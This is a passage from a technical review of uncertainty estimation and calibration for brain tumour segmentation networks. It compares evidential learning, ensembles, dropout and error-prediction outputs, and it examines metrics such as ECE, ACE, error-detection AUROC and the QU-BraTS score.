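| Dropout | 0.804 | 0.009 | 0.412 | 0.401 | 0.392 | 63.7 |
| Evidential | 0.791 | 0.017 | 0.414 | 0.458 | 0.480 | 3.4 |
| Evidential, classes weighted by size | 0.793 | 0.016 | 0.420 | 0.442 | 0.448 | 3.4 |

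On clean scans, the ensemble and dropout drew slightly better outlines and were better calibrated, while the evidential models located errors slightly better. On degraded scans, the evidential models' advantage in locating errors was much larger and their outlines were also slightly better, although every method's Dice was below 0.58 on blurred scans. In the example images, the ensemble and dropout maps mostly marked the edges of the outline, whereas the evidential map also marked errors inside it. These results are useful for a doctor checking a poor scan, but the degradations were artificial and may not resemble those of a real scanner.

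The design of the loss mattered more than the choice between an evidential model and an ensemble. When Li and colleagues trained their network to separate the basic tissue labels instead of the three nested regions, error overlap on clean scans fell from 0.414 to 0.283. An earlier evidential method for brain tumours, TBraTS, reached 0.383. The evidential model was about twice as fast as the ensemble of five networks. Dropout with ten passes took about nine times as long as the ensemble. It should take only roughly twice as long, so part of the gap probably reflects how the team implemented it.

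Their uncertainty map also made little use of the Beta distribution. By their formula, the map shows the entropy of the predicted probabilities, which depends only on the mean, so the voxels with parameters (2, 10) and (20, 100) would look identical. The evidential training seems to have improved the map by changing the mean probabilities, and they did not test whether the width of the curve carries useful information.

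### The case against the width of the curve

Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, argue that the width does not measure what its users think. They proved that several popular evidential losses, although their inventors justified them differently, all train the network to match one fixed target distribution. Suppose a share r of the voxels with a certain appearance are tumour. For a common form of the loss, the target is

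α₀ = 1 + (1 − r)/λ and α₁ = 1 + r/λ,

where λ is again the weight of the penalty. The number of training patients does not appear in the formula. If r is 0.9 and λ is 0.1, the target is exactly (2, 10), with a standard deviation of 0.10. If λ is 0.01, the target is (11, 91), with a standard deviation of 0.03. A network trained on a hundred patients has the same target as one trained on a hundred thousand, so the width depends on a setting that the researcher chose.

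This conflicts with the definition of epistemic uncertainty, which should shrink as the model learns from more data. Shen and colleagues tested the prediction by training evidential networks on more and more examples. Accuracy on test images rose, but mutual information, the usual measure of epistemic uncertainty, stayed almost constant. Expected entropy, which should reflect only the ambiguity of the data, changed with λ. Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues (2024), in *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?*, also concluded that the learned uncertainty does not match a suitable reference distribution.

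Evidential networks are still fairly good at recognising images unlike their training data. Shen and colleagues explain this without appealing to uncertainty. Training pushes the total evidence towards a large value, about 1/λ, on familiar images, and the total may stay lower on unfamiliar ones. A low total can then flag an unfamiliar image, much like an existing method that scores how unusual an input is. In their tests on small photographs, reducing λ always improved this detection.

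The proof does not strictly cover the loss that Li and colleagues used. It applies to losses that add up example by example, whereas a Dice loss depends on all the voxels together, and their penalty is calculated after removing the evidence for the correct class. But their network has the same underlying problem. A single trained network contains no record of how its prediction would have changed if it had been trained on other patients or in another run, so it has no direct source for that part of the uncertainty.

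The criticism is compatible with the brain tumour results. Li and colleagues tested whether high uncertainty values coincide with errors, which they can do even if they don't shrink with more data. A map that only ranks voxels by uncertainty could still direct a doctor to the part of an outline that needs checking. But the standard deviation would mislead a doctor who read it as an error bar, because another choice of λ could make it three times as large.

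*Courtroom Analogy* (2026) defends a newer evidential-style model on similar grounds. In a test on photographs, the model's epistemic uncertainty did fall as the training set grew. The paper acknowledges that the model shares the general limitations of evidential methods, but argues that its uncertainty values are meaningful for comparing predictions.

### Do ensembles repair the fault?

One reply is to train several evidential networks and combine them. Guennoun, Nedelec and colleagues (2026), in *Segmenting with confidence through uncertainty quantification for brain tumor imaging*, cite the result of Shen and colleagues as a reason for using five evidential networks to put error bars on meningioma volumes. The variance of the combined prediction splits into two parts:

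total variance = average of the members' V + variance of the members' p̂.

The first part is the average width of the members' own curves, which still depends on λ. If all five networks gave (2, 10) at a voxel, the standard deviation would be 0.10 however many patients they had trained on. The second part comes from disagreement between networks, and it can shrink as the training data grow. An ensemble should therefore reveal uncertainty that a single evidential network misses, but it does not remove the dependence on λ. Guennoun and colleagues gave their networks different penalty weights, which averages over the choice of λ but does not determine the right value. They compared the error bars of evidential ensembles with those from dropout, but not with those from a single evidential network or an ordinary ensemble, so it is unclear from this comparison whether the evidential training, the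 ensembling or both helped.

Shen and colleagues propose a different fix. They train several networks on random subsets of the data, then train one evidential network to reproduce the spread of those networks' predictions. This gives the Beta distribution a real target. The final network still needs only one pass, although training takes as much computation as an ensemble. On two sets of photographs, this method was among the best at recognising unfamiliar images and wrong predictions, and its epistemic uncertainty fell as the training set grew, as it should. They did not test it on segmentation.

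Ordinary ensembles may fail the same test. *On the Calibration of Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) found that epistemic uncertainty from deep ensembles, dropout and evidential learning violated theoretical requirements, including that it should fall with more data. A modified ensemble restored the expected behaviour. So combining evidential networks may still give an imperfect estimate of uncertainty.

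Even a sound estimate of epistemic uncertainty might not help a doctor find errors. *Towards Trustworthy AI for Glioma Diagnosis* (Mosquera Rojas, van der Voort and colleagues, 2026) tested a network that outlines gliomas and predicts their genetic type and grade on 236 patients. The study estimated uncertainty with dropout and ensembles, not evidential learning. Separate aleatoric and epistemic estimates did not consistently detect errors better than total uncertainty.

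### Learning where the label disagrees with the expert

The second approach avoids the missing reference by training a second output to predict whether the network's label for a voxel matches the expert's, which can be checked on the training data. McKinley, Rebsamen and colleagues (2020), in *Uncertainty-driven refinement of tumor-core segmentation*, used this idea in DeepSCAN, their entry to BraTS 2020. For every voxel and region, the network outputs a tumour probability p and a probability q that the label based on p differs from the expert's. The value of q stays below 0.5, because if a label were more likely wrong than right, the network should output the opposite label.

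Cross-entropy trains q against z, which is 1 where the network and the expert disagree and 0 elsewhere. If they disagree on three in ten voxels with a certain appearance, the penalty is lowest at q = 0.3. The network then uses q to soften the target for p. Instead of the expert's label g, the target is

w = (1 − g)q + g(1 − q).

With q = 0.3, the target is 0.7 for a tumour voxel and 0.3 for a healthy one. Human raters label voxels at the tumour's edge inconsistently, and these targets reduce those voxels' influence on training, so the network can focus on mistakes it could correct.

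In the team's 2019 version, q rarely came close to 0.5, even at blurred edges. McKinley and colleagues trace this to the loss. When w is 0.5, the cross-entropy between w and p is still 0.69 at the best possible p, and the only way to reduce it further is to make q smaller. For 2020 they subtracted this remainder, which turns the cross-entropy into a KL divergence that reaches zero when p equals w. The new loss was

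0.1 × Focal(p, g) + 0.9 × FocalKL(w, p) + 0.9 × CE(q, z),

where CE is cross-entropy and "focal" means that voxels far from their target count for more. Values of q near 0.5 then appeared.

Like the top-probability score, q estimates the total chance of error. Unlike the width of a Beta distribution, it cannot distinguish a voxel that is ambiguous despite many similar training examples from one that is unfamiliar. The network also learns q from its errors on the training scans, so if it has nearly memorised those scans, it makes few errors on them and may learn values of q that are too low for new patients.

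Averaging p and q separately across several such networks can hide disagreement between them. If one network is certain that a voxel is healthy (p = 0, q = 0) and another is certain that it is tumour (p = 1, q = 0), the averages are p = 0.5 and q = 0, which would mean an undecided label with no chance of error. McKinley and colleagues therefore convert each pair into one number, q if the label is healthy and 1 − q if it is tumour, and average those numbers. In this example the result is 0.5, the maximum uncertainty. Their entry used five networks, three viewing directions and several flipped or rotated copies of each scan, so it was slower than a single pass.

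The team also used the confidence values to improve the outlines. In some low-grade gliomas, the solid core fades gradually into the surrounding swelling, and the network missed most of the core. Where the average confidence inside the core was below 0.75, the program lowered the threshold for marking core from 0.5 to 0.05. This change, similar rules for the other regions and the removal of tiny specks together raised the mean Dice for tumour core on the validation patients from 0.80 to 0.85.

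DeepSCAN won the uncertainty task of BraTS 2020, in which 14 teams submitted maps for 166 test patients. The scoring program removed the voxels above a series of uncertainty thresholds, recalculated Dice on the rest, and deducted points for removing correct voxels. The winning margin was large, but it is weak evidence for the value of q. McKinley and colleagues had found that they scored better by treating every voxel inside the outline as certain and marking uncertainty only outside it. Their map therefore could not warn about healthy tissue that the network had marked as tumour. Mehta and colleagues show an example in which it did not flag false tumour in the brain's fluid spaces, which they call a problem for real use. McKinley and colleagues could not say whether they won because of better uncertainty estimates or because the scoring treated the inside and the outside of the outline differently.

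### Separate confidence outputs

Another team in the same challenge trained a second network to predict the first one's errors, with a target of 1 wherever the first was wrong and 0 elsewhere. The team finished sixth. Because the networks are separate, the confidence training cannot harm the outline, but the software has to run both. Some researchers instead train a network to predict a single quality score for the whole outline, which is more useful for finding scans where the segmentation failed than for finding wrong voxels.

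*Enhancing Neuro-Oncology Through Self-Assessing Deep Learning Models* (Zhou, 2025), a small student project, added one output channel to nnU-Net and trained it on BraTS 2023. At each training step, the program marked every voxel where the tumour outline was wrong, averaged this map over 3 × 3 × 3-voxel blocks, and trained the new channel to match it. The correlation between predicted and actual error was 0.634, and the Dice scores were almost the same as without the channel. However, the formulas for both the training penalty and the correlation count only voxels inside the true tumour. The channel could therefore learn to recognise missed tumour, but it had no training signal for false tumour elsewhere, such as a bright blood vessel mistaken for enhancing tissue.

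## What makes a confidence score calibrated, and are brain tumour models calibrated?

A confidence score is calibrated if it matches how often the model is right. A doctor will probably read a confidence of 0.95 at a voxel this way, expecting such labels to be right 95 times in 100. *Confidence Calibration and Predictive Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Medical Image Segmentation* (Mehrtash, Wells and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of 100 pixels that a network marks as cancer with a probability of 0.7. If the network is calibrated, about 70 of them are cancer. Calibration applies only to groups of voxels, because a single voxel either is tumour or is not.

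Calibration matters most when a doctor wants a different outline from the standard one. For example, a radiation oncologist might want to treat all tissue with at least a one-in-ten chance of being tumour. With a calibrated network, the software can draw that outline by lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.1. An overconfident network may give such tissue a probability of 0.01, so the new outline would still leave it out.

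Brain tumour networks trained in the usual way are mostly overconfident. In the study by Shet and colleagues, for example, the confidence scores of single nnU-Net models were off by 0.07 to 0.08 on average. But the size of the error depends heavily on which voxels the researchers count.

### Confidence against accuracy

To check calibration, researchers sort voxels into bins by confidence, for instance 0.90 to 0.95, and calculate the share of labels in each bin that match the expert's. A reliability diagram plots each bin's average confidence on the horizontal axis and its share of correct labels on the vertical axis. A calibrated network's points lie on the diagonal, and an overconfident network's points lie below it.

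The expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number, the average distance from the diagonal, weighted by the number of voxels in each bin:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |acc_b − conf_b|

Here n_b is the number of voxels in bin b, N is the total, acc_b is the share of correct labels in the bin and conf_b is its average confidence. Suppose a network labels 1,200 voxels around a tumour:

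| Voxels | Confidence | Correct | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.95 | 880 | 0.88 | 0.07 |
| 200 | 0.65 | 130 | 0.65 | 0 |

The ECE is (1,000 × 0.07 + 200 × 0) / 1,200 = 0.058. If we add 100,000 voxels of healthy brain far from the tumour, all labelled correctly with a confidence of 0.999, their gap is only 0.001. The ECE falls to 170 / 101,200, or about 0.002, although the network is as overconfident about the tumour as before.

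Wide bins can hide even more of the error. With ten equal-width bins, the voxels at 0.95 and those at 0.999 share a bin. The background voxels are slightly underconfident and the others overconfident, so their errors partly cancel and the ECE drops to 0.0003.

The same thing happens with real scans. Mehrtash and colleagues tested networks trained with cross-entropy on 102 patients from BraTS 2017 and found an ECE of 8.1% inside boxes drawn around the tumour, but only 1.1% over the whole volume. In *Beyond scalar losses* (2026), Lux, Berger and colleagues trained networks to outline brain metastases, which filled only 0.17% of the average scan. One network had an ECE of 0.07% over all voxels, although its confidence was off by 32 percentage points in its worst bin.

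Some researchers therefore report the average calibration error (ACE), which gives every bin the same weight, or the maximum calibration error (MCE), the gap in the worst bin. In the example with background, the ACE is 0.024 and the MCE 0.07. But with equal weighting, a bin with a handful of voxels counts as much as one with a million. For this reason, Kirscher, Kahl and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Post-Hoc Calibration in Semantic Segmentation*, consider the ACE unstable for single images and pool the voxels of many images instead.

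Others keep the ECE but count only voxels near the target. There is no agreed region, and the choice can affect which structure looks well calibrated. Kallehauge, Ren and Lassen-Ramshad (2026), in *Improving confidence in MRI-based auto-segmentation via uncertainty assessment*, outlined healthy structures in the brains of cancer patients and counted voxels within 10 mm of each reference outline. The hippocampi had a median Dice of 0.82 and an ECE of 0.14. The optic tracts had a worse Dice, 0.56, but a lower ECE, 0.07, probably partly because they are thin and a 10 mm band around them consists mostly of easy background.

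Studies also differ in which probability they plot. The survey *Uncertainty Quantification in Medical Image Segmentation* defines confidence as the probability of the label that the network chose. Barfoot et al. and Wong et al. plot the predicted probability of tumour against the share of voxels that are tumour. On their diagrams, a point above the diagonal at a probability of 0.2 means that more than 20% of the voxels given that probability were tumour. The network was overconfident that these voxels were healthy, although a point above the diagonal usually indicates underconfidence.

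### Calibrated on average, wrong for the patient

Suppose a network gives a confidence of 0.8 to a thousand voxels in each of two patients. In the first patient 95% of those voxels are labelled correctly, and in the second 65%. Accuracy across both patients is 80%, so the network looks perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is too low for the first patient and too high for the second.

In *Analyzing the Quality and Challenges of Uncertainty Estimations for Brain Tumor Segmentation*, Jungo, Balsiger and Reyes (2020) found that calibration was good over the whole dataset, where overconfident and underconfident cases averaged out, but notably poor for individual patients. They attribute part of the problem to the fact that neighbouring voxels tend to receive similar uncertainties. If a patch of such voxels is entirely tumour or entirely healthy, its labels are all right or all wrong, whatever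 the confidence.

On 200 BraTS 2021 patients, Barfoot and colleagues found that their standard network had an ACE of 0.060 when they pooled the voxels of all patients, and 0.146 when they calculated it for each patient and averaged the results. Some of the increase is probably noise, because a single patient has few voxels in the middle bins. But the per-patient figure is the relevant one for a doctor, who checks one patient's outline at a time.

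### Calibration and ranking

A calibrated score can be useless for finding mistakes. Suppose a network gives each of 1,000 voxels a confidence of 0.9 and labels 900 of them correctly. The expected calibration error (ECE) is zero, but the confidence map is a single colour, so a doctor cannot use it to find the 100 errors.

Conversely, a poorly calibrated network can separate errors from correct labels. Suppose the network gives 0.99 to the 900 correct voxels and 0.98 to the 100 wrong ones. Every error then has a lower score than every correct voxel, so a map with a suitably chosen colour scale would show all the mistakes. But the network is poorly calibrated, because every label with a confidence of 0.98 is wrong. With ordinary bins, the ECE is 0.089.

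The usual measure of ranking is the error-detection AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen wrong voxel has a higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Like the ECE, it improves when researchers include easy background. Suppose uncertainty near the tumour is no better than guessing at separating errors from correct voxels, so that half of the 1,000 correct voxels there are more uncertain than a typical error. Adding 100,000 background voxels that are all less uncertain than the errors raises the AUROC from 0.5 to 100,500 / 101,000, or 0.995.

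### Two networks with the same AUROC

Wong and colleagues tested both properties on 126 BraTS 2021 patients with their two dropout networks, the downloaded SegResNet and the U-Net they trained themselves. The networks ranked errors almost equally well, but their calibration was very different.

| | Downloaded SegResNet | Locally trained U-Net |
|---|---|---|
| Dice, whole tumour | 0.853 | 0.885 |
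| Dice, tumour core | 0.918 | 0.756 |
| Dice, enhancing tumour | 0.918 | 0.714 |
| Error-detection AUROC, predictive entropy | 0.977 | 0.975 |
| Error-detection AUROC, mutual information | 0.981 | 0.969 |
| ECE, whole tumour | 0.232 | 0.091 |
| ECE, enhancing tumour | 0.170 | 0.915 |
| Average entropy, enhancing tumour | 0.336 | 0.054 |

The local network was the better calibrated of the two on the whole tumour but far worse on enhancing tumour, which doctors use to judge response to treatment. Its entropy there was close to zero even for patients whose enhancing tumour had a Dice below 0.6, so its poor outlines looked as certain as its good ones. Wong and colleagues conclude that a high AUROC is not enough to show that a network is safe, and that researchers should also report calibration for each tumour region.

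The conclusion is sound, but the ECE of 0.915 is weak support for it. According to the paper, the reliability curve for enhancing tumour is flat, with about 40% of voxels being tumour at every predicted probability. The gap between the predicted probability and the actual share of tumour voxels is therefore largest at a predicted probability of 1, where it is about 0.6. The ECE is an average of these gaps, so it cannot exceed about 0.6 either.

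The choice of voxels may explain part of the discrepancy. Wong and colleagues counted a voxel if its predicted probability was above 0.1 or if the expert had marked it as tumour. Voxels with lower probabilities were therefore counted only if they were tumour, so the observed share of tumour in the lowest bins is 100% for any network. Suppose a perfectly calibrated network gives a probability of 0.02 to 10,000 voxels, of which 200 are tumour. The rule keeps those 200 and discards the other 9,800, so the bin shows a gap of 0.98 between the predicted and observed values. The rule also pushes the curves upwards, which could account for some of the "underconfidence" that Wong and colleagues report for SegResNet.

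Even so, missed tumour can hardly explain a value of 0.915. If the gap is at most 1 in the lowest bins and at most 0.6 elsewhere, at least 79% of the counted voxels would have to be missed tumour. The Dice score pooled over all patients could then be no higher than 0.35, but the reported average is 0.714. These figures are compatible only if the failures were concentrated in a few very large tumours, so an error in the calculation seems more likely. The near-zero entropy is better evidence that the local network was overconfident about enhancing tumour, because it does not depend on this calculation.

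There are other reasons to be cautious about the comparison. The paper gives one AUROC per network rather than one per region, so the failure on enhancing tumour may not have shown up in the AUROC simply because that region is small. SegResNet reached a Dice of 0.92 for enhancing tumour here, well above its published 0.79 on BraTS 2018. BraTS reuses scans from year to year, so some of the test patients may have been in SegResNet's original training set, which would make both its outlines and its calibration look better than they are.

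Wong and colleagues also checked whether uncertainty could help a department decide which outlines to review first. They divided the patients into four groups of about 31 by SegResNet's average entropy. The median Dice for the whole tumour fell steadily from 0.925 in the most certain group to 0.835 in the least certain. Reviewing the least certain group first would therefore find worse outlines than reviewing at random. But a median of 0.835 means that many of the flagged outlines were usable. Tumour size may also explain some of the difference, because small tumours have proportionally more boundary, which tends to raise average entropy and lower Dice.

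The local network's uncertainty was a weaker warning of error. In one patient, its Dice score for the whole tumour was only 0.552, but the average entropy was just three times that of a patient from its most certain group, and the uncertain voxels were away from the main error.

### Why overlap training makes networks overconfident

Part of the cause is the Dice loss, which pushes a voxel's probability towards 0 or 1 even when the evidence is mixed. Lux and colleagues show that it also does little to correct confident mistakes. Training adjusts the network's raw output z, and a small change in z changes the probability p in proportion to p(1 − p), so the correction to each voxel is also proportional to p(1 − p). This factor is 0.25 for a voxel with a probability of 0.5, but 0.0099 for a tumour voxel that the network gives a probability of 0.01. The correction is therefore about 25 times weaker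 for the confident mistake.

With cross-entropy, the pull is proportional to the size of the error, |g − p|, where g is the expert's label. For the same missed voxel, the error is 0.99. Among voxels that look alike, the upward pull from tumour voxels and the downward pull from healthy ones balance when p equals the true share of those voxels that are tumour.

Researchers still use the Dice loss because tumours are so small. A network trained with cross-entropy alone can get a low penalty by labelling the background correctly, and it usually draws worse outlines. To combine the advantages of both losses, Lux and colleagues changed the gradient of the Dice loss, the signal used to adjust the network during training. They replaced its factor p(1 − p) with |g − p| and kept its weighting by region size. They proved that no loss function has exactly this gradient, so their software supplies it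 to the network directly.

From their formulas, the balance for a group of voxels with a tumour share r is now at

p = r(2 − D) / [r(2 − D) + (1 − r)D],

where D is the current Dice score. With r = 0.5 and D = 0.9, p settles at 0.55 instead of running to 1. At a Dice of 0.7 it would settle at 0.65, so the method should still overestimate tumour where the outlines are poor.

On 251 test patients with brain metastases, the change reduced the gap in the worst bin from 0.32 to 0.15 for a network trained with both Dice and cross-entropy loss, while the Dice score stayed at 0.73. Each figure comes from the best of ten training runs, so small differences between methods could be due to chance, but the halving of the gap probably isn't. The result also shows that adding cross-entropy to the Dice loss, as nnU-Net does by default, does not eliminate overconfidence.

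### Correcting the scores after training

Temperature scaling is the simplest remedy. It divides every raw output by the same number, the temperature T, before converting it to a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z/T)).

If T is greater than 1, all probabilities move towards 0.5. In the earlier example of 1,200 voxels, a temperature of 1.48 lowers the confidence of the overconfident voxels from 0.95 to 0.88, which matches their accuracy. It also lowers the confidence of the 200 well-calibrated voxels from 0.65 to 0.60, which is too low. The ECE still falls from 0.058 to 0.008.

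Researchers find T by minimising the cross-entropy on labelled patients that the network was not trained on. Few patients are enough. Kirscher and colleagues used 50 and found that calibration measures largely stabilised from 25 patients upwards.

Temperature scaling divides the logits by T, which never moves a probability across 0.5, so the outline stays the same. The voxels' confidence ranking within a tumour region also stays the same, so the error-detection AUROC does not change. Temperature scaling can calibrate the numbers on an uncertainty map, but it cannot make the map better at separating right voxels from wrong ones.

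More flexible corrections can give each label its own adjustment. One of them, matrix scaling, has 30 parameters for the five labels in BraTS 2024 and can change which label is most probable. Kirscher and colleagues show a case where such a correction altered the boundary of a brain tumour. They designed versions that cannot change the chosen label, and these kept strong calibration without lowering Dice. Clinical staff would not expect a correction of the confidence values to change the tumour's outline.

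In *Calibrating Segmentation Networks with Margin-based Label Smoothing*, Murugesan, Liu and colleagues (2022) found that temperature scaling sometimes worsened calibration when they segmented the heart, abdominal organs and prostate. The choice of voxels for fitting the temperature also matters, because the easy background can dominate the fit as it dominates the ECE. In *Calibration and Uncertainty Visualisation in Medical Image Segmentation*, a master's thesis on lymph nodes in CT scans, Reitani fitted the temperature only on a region around the target and reduced the ECE by up to 56%.

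### Training for calibration

Barfoot and colleagues added the calibration error to the training loss. At each step, the software sorts the voxels of a scan into 20 bins by tumour probability, compares the average probability in each bin with the share of its voxels that are actually tumour, and penalises the gaps. A scan has millions of voxels, enough to do this for one patient at a time. The "hard" version assigns each voxel to one bin, while the "soft" version shares it between neighbouring bins, which smooths the probabilities more.

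They trained on 1,000 BraTS 2021 patients, used 51 for choosing the model and fitting the temperature, and tested on 200.

| Method | Dice | ACE, average per patient | ACE, all patients pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dice and cross-entropy | 0.905 | 0.146 | 0.060 |
| Cross-entropy only | 0.895 | 0.142 | 0.047 |
| Dice and cross-entropy, then temperature scaling | 0.905 | 0.135 | 0.033 |
| Dice, cross-entropy and hard calibration loss | 0.905 | 0.132 | 0.050 |
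| Dice, cross-entropy and soft calibration loss | 0.888 | 0.102 | 0.025 |

Temperature scaling reduced the pooled error by 45% but the average error per patient by only 8%. This would be expected if some patients' probabilities are too extreme and others' are not, because a single temperature moves them all in the same direction. Rousseau, Becker and colleagues (2020), in *Post Training Uncertainty Calibration of Deep Networks For Medical Image Segmentation*, had similarly found on BraTS 2018 that corrections after training improved average calibration but left the variation between patients about the same.

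The soft calibration loss did best on both measures, reducing the error per patient by 30%. It also lowered Dice by 0.017, because smoother probabilities blur the boundary. The hard version did not affect Dice but was only about as good as temperature scaling, which is much easier to add to an existing network. A department that uses the probabilities to set treatment margins may have reason to accept the lower Dice, but one that mainly needs an accurate outline has little reason to.

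These gains come partly from training on the measure used for testing. Barfoot and colleagues found less improvement in the ECE than in the ACE, and on BraTS even the best method left an average error of 0.10 per patient. The test patients also came from the same collection as the training patients. Lux and colleagues warn that corrections fitted after training tend to work less well on data from other sources, such as a hospital with different scanners.

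### Averaging several networks

Averaging an ensemble's predictions can also reduce overconfidence. If four networks give a voxel a tumour probability of 0.99 and one gives 0.2, the average is 0.83. Averaging reduces overconfidence only where the networks differ.

Mehrtash and colleagues trained 100 networks with each of two losses, Dice and cross-entropy, and averaged the outputs of up to 50 of them. Inside bounding boxes around brain tumours, an ensemble of 50 cross-entropy networks lowered the ECE from 8.1% to 3.3%. Over whole volumes, 50 Dice networks lowered it from 1.2% to 0.5%. Most of the benefit came from the first few networks, and averaging only five Dice networks reduced the mean cross-entropy penalty on brain tumours by about 62%. Dropout was less reliable, and with the cross-entropy networks it raised the ECE inside the boxes from 8.1% to 13.4%.

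Those networks worked on two-dimensional slices and drew poor outlines by current standards. Even the best ensemble had a Dice of at most 0.74 for enhancing tumour. Current networks have less to gain from averaging. When Shet and colleagues averaged three nnU-Nets, the ECE fell only from roughly 0.07 to 0.06. Kirscher and colleagues also treat ensembles as often still miscalibrated, and apply their corrections to the averaged output of five nnU-Nets.

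Network design can also affect calibration. Kallehauge and colleagues replaced the half of nnU-Net that condenses the scan with a deeper version. On 15 test patients, the median ECE for the optic chiasm, where the optic nerves cross, fell from 0.09 to 0.06, but Dice also fell, from 0.63 to 0.61. The five networks in the ensemble disagreed much less, which Kallehauge and colleagues count as an improvement in reliability. But less disagreement is an improvement only if the networks agree on the right answer, and the outlines of the chiasm and pituitary gland were slightly worse.

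A better-calibrated network is not necessarily more uncertain where it makes mistakes. In the example images from Barfoot and colleagues, the calibration loss often made the probabilities less extreme in areas that the network had wrongly marked or missed, but not always. Their loss compares totals within each bin and ignores where the voxels are, so it cannot reward a network for being uncertain in the right part of the scan.

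## Do the voxels marked uncertain coincide with the voxels that are wrong?

To be useful for correcting an outline, an uncertainty map should flag most of the wrong voxels, and most of the voxels it flags should be wrong. Dorfner and colleagues write that areas marked as uncertain are the most likely to contain mistakes, but this can be true even when the map leaves half the mistakes unmarked.

Suppose a network's outline contains 900 voxels of real tumour and 100 of healthy tissue, and misses 100 tumour voxels. Its Dice score is 1,800 / 2,000 = 0.90. The software flags every voxel whose uncertainty exceeds a threshold.

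| | Total | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tumour, correctly marked | 900 | 90 | 810 |
| Healthy tissue marked as tumour | 100 | 60 | 40 |
| Tumour left out | 100 | 40 | 60 |
| All | 1,100 | 190 | 910 |

Flagged voxels are wrong more often than unflagged ones (53% against 11%), and excluding them raises Dice on the remaining voxels to 1,620 / 1,720 = 0.94. But half of the 200 errors are not flagged, and 47% of the flagged voxels are correct.

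The table omits healthy voxels that the network correctly left outside the outline. Real maps flag some of these too. If the map flagged 500 of them, only 14% of the flagged voxels would be errors. Dice on the remaining voxels would still be 0.94, because Dice does not count correctly labelled healthy tissue.

In *Analyzing the Quality and Challenges of Uncertainty Estimations for Brain Tumor Segmentation*, Jungo, Balsiger and Reyes combined the two requirements in the error overlap, the Dice-like measure that Li and colleagues later used too. In the example without the extra 500 voxels, the overlap is 200 / 390 = 0.51. They concluded that voxel uncertainty located errors poorly within individual patients, but that summarising it over the whole patient was useful for finding failed segmentations. Later results are similar, with Li and colleagues reporting a best overlap of 0.42 on clean glioma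 scans. If a map flags as many voxels as there are errors, an overlap of 0.42 means that it finds 42% of the errors and 58% of its flags are false alarms.

### The QU-BraTS score

Mehta, Filos and colleagues (2020), in *Uncertainty Evaluation Metric for Brain Tumour Segmentation*, introduced a score for the BraTS challenge based on hiding uncertain voxels. Each team submits an uncertainty map for each tumour region, with values from 0 to 100. The scoring program hides voxels whose uncertainty is at or above a threshold τ, calculates Dice on the rest, and repeats this for a series of thresholds. Dice should rise as τ falls.

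A map could achieve this by hiding almost everything, so the program also records how many correct voxels it has hidden. With TP the number of correctly marked tumour voxels still visible, the share of hidden tumour is

FTP = (TP at 100 − TP at τ) / TP at 100.

FTN is the same share for correctly unmarked healthy voxels. Plotting Dice, FTP and FTN against τ gives three curves, and the score combines the areas under them (AUC), scaled from 0 to 1:

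Score = [AUC(Dice) + (1 − AUC(FTP)) + (1 − AUC(FTN))] / 3.

The formula does not penalise hiding a wrong voxel. In one of two example slices, lowering the threshold to 25 raised Dice from 0.94 to 0.97 but hid 10% of the correct tumour. In the other, it raised Dice from 0.92 to 0.975 but hid 25% of the correct tumour. At that single threshold, the formula gives the first slice 0.956 and the second 0.905, although the second has the higher Dice.

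The penalty can also make an informative map score worse than no map. The next table applies the formula to the 1,100 voxels above at one threshold, assuming the program hides no correctly labelled healthy voxels.

| Map | Dice on visible voxels | Correct tumour hidden | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing flagged | 0.900 | 0% | 0.967 |
| Flags inside and outside the outline | 0.942 | 10% | 0.947 |
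| Only the flags outside the outline | 0.918 | 0% | 0.973 |

Flagging voxels as uncertain inside the predicted tumour outline lowers the score unless Dice rises by more than the share of correctly labelled tumour voxels that are flagged. In this example, the flags cover 60 of the 100 voxels wrongly labelled as tumour, which a doctor would want to know about, but the score still falls.

The penalty for flagging healthy tissue is much weaker. A brain has roughly 1.3 million voxels of one cubic millimetre, so flagging 1% of its healthy tissue would give a doctor about 13,000 more voxels to check, 13 times as many as in the example tumour. At a single threshold, this lowers the score by 0.003 points.

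The score also depends on the scale of the uncertainty values, because the thresholds are fixed. Mehta and colleagues tested several methods on 50 patients from BraTS 2019. For the whole tumour, a deep ensemble scored 0.968 with mutual information as the uncertainty measure and 0.909 with predictive entropy. Mutual information is usually much smaller than entropy, so fewer voxels probably reached the thresholds. A blank uncertainty map would also score about 0.968 for outlines with a Dice of 0.90. With entropy, a single network scored 0.926, higher than the ensemble. Mehta and colleagues found no clear winner among the methods.

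### The 2020 challenge

In 2020 the organisers ranked the 14 teams separately for each test patient and each tumour region, 498 rankings in all. DeepSCAN, McKinley and colleagues' network, which predicts where its own label is wrong, placed about second on average, while the two teams that shared second prize placed about fourth.

One of those two rescaled its network's top probability to the range from 0 to 100. The other trained five networks and set the uncertainty to zero wherever the probability passed hand-chosen thresholds. A team that averaged 40 predictions per region came third, and one that ran its network 20 times with dropout and altered copies of the scan came fifth. The simplest confidence score competed well with methods that need many more predictions. But each team used its own segmentation network, and Mehta and colleagues note that this prevents a clean comparison of the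 uncertainty methods.

They also found that good segmentation did not guarantee good uncertainty. Four teams that tied for 13th of 78 in the segmentation task came joint second, fifth and joint sixth for uncertainty. Still, the two abilities were related. DeepSCAN, fourth in segmentation, had the best outlines of the 14 teams, and the rank correlation between the segmentation and uncertainty rankings is about 0.57. Some of this correlation is built in, because the uncertainty score starts from the Dice of the full outline.

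The team Alpaca's results show why the score needs both penalties. Alpaca defined uncertainty as 100 × (1 − p), where p is the probability of tumour, so a voxel that was almost certainly healthy, with p = 0.01, had an uncertainty of 99. Its maps therefore marked the entire healthy brain as uncertain. Alpaca ranked second on the Dice curve alone, first when the organisers added either penalty by itself, and seventh when they added both.

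The score did not penalise DeepSCAN's shortcut of marking uncertainty only outside its tumour outline, as in the last row of the table above. Mehta and colleagues suggest replacing the Dice curve with separate curves for precision, the share of voxels marked as tumour that are tumour, and recall, the share of the tumour that the network marked. In the example, flags outside the outline leave precision at 0.90 however many there are, while flags inside raise it to 0.95. With separate curves, a team would have to flag false tumour to score well.

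### Errors or expert disagreement

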